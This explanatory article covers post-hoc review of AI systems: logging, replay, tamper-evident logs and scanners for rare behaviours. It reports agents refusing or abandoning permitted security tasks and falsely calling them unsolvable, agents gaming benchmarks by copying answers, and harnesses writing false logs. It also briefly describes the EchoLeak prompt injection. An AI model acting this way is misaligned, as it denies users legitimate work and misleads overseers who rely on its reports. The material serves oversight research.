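# Reviewing AI behaviour after the fact: logs, explanations and what they change in training

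## What a review after the fact is

Reviewing AI behaviour after the fact means using the records an AI system left to work out what it did, why it did it, and what its developers should change in the next version. The practice borrows from air accident investigation and military debriefing. It applies to chatbots, models that score loan applications, and programs that browse the web and run code on someone's behalf.

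When a bank's model refuses a loan application, the applicant may ask why, as the law in some places entitles her to. To answer her, the bank has to establish what happened: which version of the model scored her, what figures it received, what score it produced and where the bank had set the cut-off. The bank also has to find out why it happened, meaning which of those figures lowered the score. Finally, someone has to decide what should change, which could be her file, the model, or nothing if she cannot afford the loan. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The bank may know every figure that went in and still not know why the score was low. A clerk may tell her that her debts are too high, which is plausible, when the actual cause was an income field that someone had left blank.

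Accident investigators organise their work around the same three questions. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) call them factual, explanatory and practical. They treat the practical question as the purpose of an investigation, because investigators study past events to make future ones safer.

Answering these questions for an AI system takes several steps. The bank has to record the application and the model's output at the time, because no one can recover them later if it doesn't. Someone then searches the records, which is easy for one applicant with a reference number but hard when reviewers want to know whether the model has refused ten thousand other people in the same way. Next, the reviewers explain the single decision and then look for its cause, which may lie much further back, such as in the training data. The developer retrains the model to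 remove the fault and tests the new version, often on old cases, before releasing it. A mistake at one step affects the steps that follow. For example, if the bank's records show the applicant's debts but omit the blank field, a reviewer will blame the debts, and the developer will retrain the model to correct a fault it doesn't have.

Live monitoring uses some of the same tools as review after the fact, but it is a separate job. A monitor watches a system while it runs and can stop a payment or halt a program before it does harm, but it must decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far. A reviewer can examine the whole course of events, its outcome and perhaps thousands of similar cases, but can't undo any of it. Testers working before release can try anything they like, but they have no real use of the system to examine. Testing and review can overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI agents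 under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the test logs became evidence about a real attack.

### What reviewers read

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record produced by using an AI system, including inputs and outputs, calls to outside tools and their results, error messages, times and settings. A loan model's log may be a single line per applicant. An agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, can produce hundreds of pages. The ordered log of one conversation or agent run is called a transcript. It may include a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text that many language models write before they answer or act. The trace reads like a statement of the model's reasons, but in any given case it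 may not be one.

Reading transcripts can change how reviewers interpret a result. In a worked example from Dubois and colleagues, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. The score alone suggested a lack of skill, but when the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that in several the agent had declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous. Nobody can read every transcript in a large collection, so reviewers also use scanners, which are automated detectors built from fixed rules or a language model. Scanners search the logs and pick out candidates for review, and the same scanner can run during the model's work or afterwards.

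A reviewer's access to an AI system limits what the review can find. White-box access means access to the model's internals and training data, grey-box access means access to the logs of its deployment, and black-box access means only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. EU law calls the organisation that develops an AI system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer. A bank that buys its loan model from a software company is a deployer, and it may hold the logs while the provider keeps the model's internals to itself. Digital forensics researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology write in Gizmodo's *Forensics tool reanimates the brains of AIs that fail* that techniques for inspecting a failed system exist but need its internal data, which an investigator of a proprietary system has no guarantee of getting.

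### Why a model's weights do not state its reasons

Even full access would not settle the matter, because of how developers make these models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers, which start out more or less random. In the first stage of training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that comes next in a text, adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they get a higher score, called the reward. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a second model,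 the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use its scores instead. Sometimes training reinforces a way of getting a high score that the designers never intended, which is called reward hacking.

Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody has to write down a rule at any stage for why the model should give one answer and not another. A reviewer who has all the weights can in principle repeat the calculation behind an answer, but no step contains a rule such as "refuse, because the income is missing", and a single weight contributes to a vast number of unrelated answers. This difficulty is older than language models. Scientific American reported that developers of neural networks for image recognition and car autopilots often did not know how a network had arrived at a decision, and so struggled to find out what had gone wrong.

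A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced afterwards by a method or model separate from the process that made the decision. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it identifies what produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible. The clerk's remark about debts was plausible but unfaithful. Checking faithfulness generally takes an experiment, because reading an explanation only shows whether it is plausible. The bank could fill in the missing income, leave the debts unchanged, and run the application through the same model again, which is called replay. If the model now approves the loan, the debts alone cannot explain the refusal.

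### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Aviation had institutions for this kind of inquiry long before it had good data. The first national air accident investigation agency dates from 1915. In 1951 aviation experts wrote Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, to standardise investigations across member states. According to Longreads, the industry made the "blameless postmortem" a legal principle. Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Recorders on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 parameters.

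Two habits of accident investigators are relevant to AI. They keep their findings separate from any inquiry into blame or liability so that pilots and mechanics will speak openly, and they rarely expect a single cause. Winfield and colleagues describe the "Swiss cheese" model, in which safety depends on layers of partial defences (alarms, staff training, management decisions, regulation) and an accident happens when the holes in all of them line up. The refused loan might have required a typing error, a form that accepted a blank, a model that treated the blank as zero income and a clerk who did not check.

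In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal status data. They wanted it for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and also for establishing accountability, which fits a little awkwardly with aviation's separation of learning from blame. In *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield described the proposal as covering "all robots (and AIs)". The name can mislead, because "black box" in computing usually means a system whose inner workings are hidden, while here it means the device that lets investigators examine them. Winfield and Jirotka called it "ethical" because they thought deploying a social robot without one would be irresponsible.

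Under the 2022 draft standard, the recorder stores time-stamped data about the robot's sensors, its motor commands, the motors' actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flow only from robot to recorder, so recording cannot disturb the robot. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Winfield and colleagues also hope the recorder could help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", though they concede in a footnote that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way principle. Almost all the operational fields are optional, including the one for a decision and its reason.

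*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that such a recorder, by keeping a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, would allow an investigator "to discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is reasonable to hope for if the robot has a distinct component for ethical reasoning whose states a person can read. A recording of a language model's internal states is mostly numbers that a person can't readily interpret.

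A staged accident shows what a recorder can do in an easier case. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse scene that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. A worker wearing a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps the arms lift) scuffles with a colleague, who falls. The worker is later found unconscious after a box has dropped on him. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the witnesses and read the exoskeleton's log, which was designed to store 12 values every second. The senior manager suspected that the worker had been upset and had made a wrong movement, but the log showed every value dropping to zero when the box fell, because the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had planned. The investigators were much less certain about the scuffle. The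 log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. Among other things, the investigators recommended an alarm for failed sensors. This was only one staged event, and a power cut is a very easy cause to identify from a log.

### After-Action Review for AI

Reviewers also need a procedure for going through the evidence a recorder supplies. The US Army developed one in the mid-1970s, the After-Action Review, in which soldiers discuss after an exercise what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for one person assessing an AI agent. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. The assessor then works through the agent's decisions in a loop, predicting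 what should happen, watching, describing what happened, saying why it happened, looking at the agent's explanation, and saying what to change. The review ends with a questionnaire on the whole session.

The researchers tried this on a custom game built in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent decides each round which troops to invest in. The agent chose its moves by searching a tree of possible actions, enemy replies and resulting positions, and the explanation was a drawing of part of that tree. Reviewers could therefore see part of the actual decision process, whereas reviewers of language models have no such view.

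Eleven students took part in a first study and 22 in a second, in which some saw the tree in depth and others saw only its top layer. Many participants in the first study said that the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one found the procedure unhelpful. In the second, those who saw the deeper tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the rest. Some of them identified specific wrong predictions by the agent, while the others only disagreed with its strategy. Several participants in the first study read too much into the explanation and felt certain of the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two steps ahead. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the studies were small and provide little evidence about whether the participants understood the agent accurately.

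A controlled experiment came closer to answering that question. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) recruited 65 people who knew such games but had no training in AI, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the procedure. Everyone saw the same game and the same explanations, which contained ten known bugs. In one bug, the agent predicted that a building would produce two new units in a round, though it can make only one.

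| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a real bug | 18% | 12% |

The paper's main claim is that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. This figure comes from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of bugs found rose roughly threefold, which is a large gain from a set of questions and a rule about finishing one part of the diagram before starting the next. People using the procedure still missed about three quarters of the bugs, even though all the bugs were in the explanations they were given to inspect.

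## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that her new $480 coffee machine arrived with a scratched case. Under the shop's policy since 1 September, she should keep the machine and get a 10% refund, $48. The agent searches the shop's documents, finds the March policy, which promised a full refund for any damage, and pays her $480. A supervisor who expected $48 and sees $480 will probably assume the agent misplaced a decimal point.

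Both explanations fit the payment, so a reviewer needs a record of what came before and after it. For this invented case, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Item | What the log holds | What it rules in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The shop requested "support-large"; the provider reported the same build as in August | Counts against a recent model update as the cause |
| System prompt (the shop's standing instructions) | "Apply the refund policy. Ask a supervisor about refunds over $500." | Rules out an instruction to refund in full; explains why no supervisor saw the case |
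| Full context | Everything the model received, in order: instructions, complaint, order details, one passage of policy | Rules out a customer who demanded $480; confirms that the model never received the September policy |
| Retrieved documents | The March policy, with its text and the time of the search | Rules in the old policy as a possible cause |
| Tool calls and results | The agent requested a refund of 480.00; the payment system confirmed 480.00 | Rules out a payment system that turned 48 into 480 |
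| Sampling settings | Moderate randomness, no fixed seed | Leaves open that a second run would have gone differently |
| Output served | "I've refunded the full $480, as our policy covers damage." | Counts against a misplaced decimal |
| Later human edits | The next day, the supervisor changed the case note to "decimal error" | Keeps his guess from passing as the agent's own account |

The log needs both the retrieved document and the full context because a program, often called the harness, sits between the model and everything else. The harness assembles the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. It may shorten a document or leave it out, so a log entry for the search does not show what the model read. The logging system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore stores the complete context before each model call. It also stores both the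 model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the model behind a name may change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the sampling settings someone requests and those the harness sends, because they may differ.

If the shop had logged only the payment, a reviewer could not choose between the two explanations. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that an auditor in this position return the verdict "undecidable" and name the missing record. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent sends an email that needed prior approval, its log shows no approval, and the server that would have held the approval has lost an hour of records. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because someone may have approved the email during that hour.

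Even the full record shows only that the model read the March policy and paid what that policy promised, not that the policy caused the payment. To test whether it did, a reviewer would have to replay the case with the September policy instead.

Standards bodies have not yet agreed on a common list of fields to record. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which covers requirements and an information model for event logs, was still a final draft in September 2026.

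### What developers and deployers should keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first, along with reasoning traces, times and identifiers. System documentation is needed because a log of one decision doesn't show earlier changes to the system.

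The documentation should include a change log for each new model version, listing new training data, feedback, training methods and changes to the surrounding code. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. Without a change log, an outside investigator would not even know which changes to suspect.

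Ezell and colleagues want a record of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the agent uses it. Activity logs can miss this. For example, if an agent works in a web browser, a log of screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. In the refund case, the record would cover the state of the shop's document store, where someone had left the March policy.

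An incident report can contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings that are not sensitive, and basic facts about the tools. The company should leave the complete logs out of the report but keep them and share them with investigators on request. Serious incidents may also justify giving investigators access to the model itself, in the same version and environment as in the incident.

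Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting how long logs are kept, because storage costs money and the logs contain personal data. A company could extend the default period when an incident needs investigation, and the period would be longer for agents that help with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. They reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. EU law also regulates how long companies keep the logs of high-risk systems. Some approved customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. A 30-day limit could also be a problem for the shop if it first notices the wrong refunds in its quarterly accounts.

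In 2025, security researchers found a vulnerability, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make it reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace.

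### Access levels and the order of volatility

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that what an investigation can conclude depends more on the investigator's access to the AI system than on the type of system. They illustrate this with a hypothetical AI financial adviser that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

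The model's provider has white-box access and traces the steering, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the data for the model's later training. The advisory firm has grey-box access. It compares prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and finds that a suspicious document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. The firm has medium confidence in these findings, which concern how the system behaved in use. A regulator with black-box access can only study a substitute model built to imitate the original. It can demonstrate a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs, so its confidence is low.

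These grades are part of a constructed story, and they depend on the cause being in the training data. In the refund case, the shop is better placed than the provider to find the cause, because the fault lies in the shop's own documents. A provider with all the weights but no copy of the March policy would find little. The customer, with black-box access, knows only that she received $480 and a friendly message. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the three levels as idealised, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system prompt.

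Investigators also have to decide what to collect first. Digital forensics has long had an "order of volatility", under which they start with whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems, from the most volatile evidence to the least:

1. memory on the processors that run the model, which the next request may overwrite
2. the assembled context, meaning the full text the model received
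3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the host computer's memory, including the harness's running state
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the retrieval store
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. the model's weights and saved checkpoints
9. the training data and the records of how the developer used it

Unless the shop logs the context, the context usually disappears when the request ends. The retrieval store lasts longer, but the shop's staff may delete the March policy as soon as they notice it. Deleting it would be a sensible repair, but would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong unless someone had saved a copy.

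The most perishable evidence, near the top of the list, is often available only to someone who set up logging beforehand, while the most durable, the weights and training data at the bottom, usually stays with the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". The organisation that first notices the harm may therefore have neither kind of evidence. They offer the scheme as a starting point and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations.

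### Why a replay may give a different answer

A reviewer who runs the complete input again often will not get the same refund. The most familiar reason is that a program deliberately draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

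In practice, running the same prompt again usually doesn't reproduce the same output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the main cause to how servers group requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how its software splits up long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy and when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks higher.

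The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

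Their fix slowed generation. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, built on the same work, for another widely used serving program. A shop that rents its model depends on the provider to offer such a mode. The shop's own log cannot include the other customers' requests that were processed in the same batch as the coffee machine complaint.

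Repeatable arithmetic would not help if the provider had since changed the model. Providers may update or retire a model without notice, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun see no established way for an outside investigator to check which version produced a past output. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. The documents the agent reads can also change. If the shop has deleted the March policy, a rerun will find the September one and refund $48, and a careless reviewer may conclude that nothing is wrong with the agent.

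To deal with this, developers can return logged results during a replay instead of fresh ones. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replayed six recorded failures this way, without calling the model, and got identical runs across 20 repetitions of each. Such a replay lets a reviewer retrace the incident step by step or test the code around the model, but it doesn't test what the model would do. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) returns logged results up to a chosen point and then makes a real model call. After that point the agent may request something the log doesn't contain, so the reviewer needs a rule for handling those requests.

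For the refund, a reviewer could restore the log up to the policy search and let the model continue many times with the old March policy, then many times with the new September policy. If the model arrived at $480 in nearly every run with the old policy and hardly ever with the new one, that would be good evidence that the old policy caused the error, as long as the provider still ran the same model. A single run with each policy would be much weaker evidence.

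### Making later edits detectable

All of this assumes that the log is still as the harness wrote it. Suppose someone who wants to hide the mistake changes 480 to 48 in the log. A hash chain can expose the edit. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different code. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of the log stores its number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, computed as

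h(n) = SHA-256( h(n−1), n, content of row n )

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. An auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch. After the edit, the refund row no longer matches its stored hash. If the culprit replaces that hash, the next row still contains the old one, so he has to change that row too, and every row after it.

Someone with full control of a hash-chained log can rewrite the whole chain. The usual defence is to give the latest hash to an outside party at intervals, so that a rewritten chain would not match that party's copy. Another is to compute the hashes with a secret key. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a keyed chain detected all 500 trial edits, deletions, reorderings and forgeries. But the simulated attacker did not have the key, and a company that runs its own log may well have it.

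None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because no one had changed the logs after the harness wrote them.

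Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, unmodified and found that it omitted model replies from its log in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Closer reading of the log would not have helped much. When the researchers altered other logs in one place each, the best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while human readers flagged 37% and 10%.

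The researchers got far better results by comparing the log with a second record, which they kept themselves and the harness could not write to. It covered the traffic between harness and model and the programs the agent ran. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. However, the tasks lasted at most seven minutes. On an earlier set, the method also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions to the rules.

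The shop's bank statement is already one such outside record. It shows that $480 left the account, whatever the agent logged. The bank has no record of which policy the model read, so the document store would have to log its own searches. Approvals also need an outside record. If the agent's log includes a supervisor's confirmation of a refund, Zhao would treat that as evidence of a confirmation in the agent's interface, and would look for an approval on a separate server that names the recipient and the amount. Even that approval would not show whether the supervisor understood what he was approving.

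## Searching large collections of logs for a behaviour

After finding one wrong refund, the shop's supervisor will want to know how many other customers received one. If the log includes the file name of every document the agent retrieved, he can search for the March policy and have a list in seconds. Other faults are harder to find. An agent can refuse a task, or tell a customer that a parcel is on its way when it isn't, in many different wordings, and no field in the log marks these cases. To find them, the supervisor needs a scanner, and he needs to know how often it is wrong.

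### The seven-step procedure

In April 2026 Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, divided this kind of search into seven steps: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore it, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it, and use the results. Their worked example is the set of cybersecurity exercises on which a model did unexpectedly badly.

The exercises came from Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level tasks in which an agent must solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. An attempt passed only if the agent submitted the right flag, so an agent that declined to try got the same mark as one that tried and failed. The researchers wanted to find out whether the scores measured skill fairly. To build the database, they removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models, and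 standardised the fields.

They then read some of the transcripts and noticed the refusals. To see how common these were, they searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed many, because the models worded them differently, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. A longer list would have caught more, but only in wordings that someone had already seen. "Dangerous" is also an ordinary word in security work, so searching for it can also match messages that aren't refusals.

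In the fourth step, the researchers replaced the vague question of whether the evaluation had worked with whether the agents had refused, which they could look for in the text. A refusal could be direct ("I'm not able to") or indirect, such as drifting into a side activity. The scanner was a language model that received the whole transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal, meaning that the agent never attempted the task. The researchers considered stopping at the first sign of refusal, which would have been cheaper, but some models refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on ten or twenty transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the security exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified its instructions. They also recommend asking a scanner to cite the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report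 things that are not in the transcript.

To validate the scanner, one researcher labelled transcripts by hand. On 400 samples, the scanner's F1 score for telling refusals from non-refusals was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of refusals found, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. With all four labels, the scanner agreed with the researcher 99.0% of the time. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these figures. While checking the results, they found models that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same validation set, although fresh transcripts would have been a stricter test.

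In the last step, a reviewer might rerun the refused attempts or count refusals by model. The problem occurred in more than one set of exercises. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wynne and Ududec of the same institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts in 2025 and found a model that had used the tool for submitting answers to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks.

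### Keyword rules, classifiers and language models

Keyword rules still suit anything that a log records in a fixed form, such as the error "command not found". *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent runs, uses rule-based scanners to extract recorded facts, such as a person's approval of a tool call, and uses language models only to classify behaviour. Rules take little compute and return the same result every time. One careful person can usually label the examples needed to check a rule, but must also read some transcripts it did not match to find cases it missed.

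A classifier is a model, usually small, trained on labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories, such as toxic and harmless. Many classifiers give a probability, so the reviewer has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Reviewers validate a classifier by comparing its results with human labels at several cut-offs and checking whether, for instance, about 85% of the texts it scores at 0.85 are toxic.

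A classifier can wrongly flag text that only superficially resembles its target. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers judged the classifiers against a language model's scores for how concerning each conversation was. On 200 conversations, those scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores.

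A language-model scanner works from written instructions, so a reviewer can change what it looks for by editing a paragraph. Small differences in wording can change what it flags. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner, built by the seven-step procedure, that checks whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning trace. The scanner's instructions distinguish ideas the model tries out from the conclusion it reaches. Without that distinction, the scanner could flag a model as inconsistent for considering one answer before settling on another.

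Validating this kind of scanner takes more work because people often disagree about the behaviour itself. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce gives the example of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which even people find hard to define consistently. For such behaviours, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters, ideally ones who haven't seen the scanner's labels, and measuring how much they agree. They also recommend validating the whole set-up again whenever the scanner's model changes. Some models rate their own outputs, or those of similar models, more highly, so a scanner may rate one company's model more favourably than another's.

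### Why most alarms about a rare behaviour are false

Even a well-validated scanner can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, and in 100 of them (0.1%) the agent told a customer that it had issued a refund when it hadn't. The scanner flags 90% of the transcripts with the behaviour (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of those without it (its specificity). It would therefore flag 90 transcripts correctly and 999 wrongly.

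| | False refund claim | No false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The scanner is still useful, since people can read 1,089 transcripts far more easily than 100,000. But reporting the raw alarm rate as the rate of false refund claims would overstate the true rate by a factor of almost eleven.

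A correction that epidemiologists use for screening tests can recover the true rate. The observed alarm rate is made up of true alarms and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 1.089%, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

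When the behaviour is this rare, a small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the company believed the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula would return 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it believed 98.9%, the result would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. People would have to label about 38,000 transcripts without the behaviour to measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence.

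Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of work for a different reason. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed cases, and that finding them would mean reading some 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contained the behaviour. If only 0.1% did, the company would have to read all 100,000. In practice, it could read every alarm and report at least 90 cases, but it would know much less about the ten the scanner missed.

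Finding no cases in a sample is also limited evidence that a behaviour is absent. If a behaviour occurred in 5% of transcripts and human readers caught 80% of the cases, the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts would be about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore treat 75 clean transcripts as enough to rule out a rate of 5% or more. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,700 transcripts.

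### Measured error rates

The 99% specificity in this example is better than the scanners achieved in Mohl and colleagues' tests. The researchers gave two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same instructions to scan transcripts for four flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test agents. The flaws were an answer the agent could find without doing the work, a broken tool, a vague answer format, and a task the agent could pass by guessing. The researchers then compared the models' flags with human grades.

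| Flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |
| Vague answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Guessable task | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |

The best specificity in the table is 97%, for GPT-5.4 on vague answer formats. A scanner that performed this well would raise about 3,000 false alarms and find 25 real cases in the company's 100,000 transcripts. Neither model was consistently better. Counting a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it raised sensitivity for vague formats to 61%, with a specificity of 87%.

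Some of these figures are very uncertain. GPT-5.4's sensitivity to broken tools could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%, because few transcripts had a confirmed fault. To find enough of them, the researchers had people read a higher share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest, then weighted the results to correct for this. For example, if a scanner flags 100 transcripts and passes 900, and people read 25 of each, every flagged transcript they read counts as four and every passed one as 36. A single missed fault among the 25 passed transcripts can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

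The human grades have weaknesses too. Graders could see the scanner's output while grading the test set, which Dubois and colleagues advise against, and this may have biased their grades towards the scanner's. Mohl and colleagues also warn that people may have missed faults in long transcripts full of code.

Many false alarms came from scanners lacking context about the tasks. In CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published research, the designers deliberately leave software packages uninstalled, and scanners reported this as a fault. On CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, the scanners flagged almost every transcript as a possible leak of answers, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. A refusal is easier to recognise from the transcript alone, which may be one reason the refusal scanner scored much better.

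The scanners were still useful, because some of the flaws were common. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels on the resulting graph, but it copied the labels from the plotting script. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, some models found the human-written fix in the project's version history. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses AI tools to look for cheating in its evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

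### Clio and search without a preset question

A scanner finds only what someone has thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in December 2024, to show its staff patterns in conversations with Claude that nobody had anticipated, without their having to read the conversations. It works in six steps:

1. **Summary.** A small language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
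2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. **Minimum group size.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
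4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description reveals private information.
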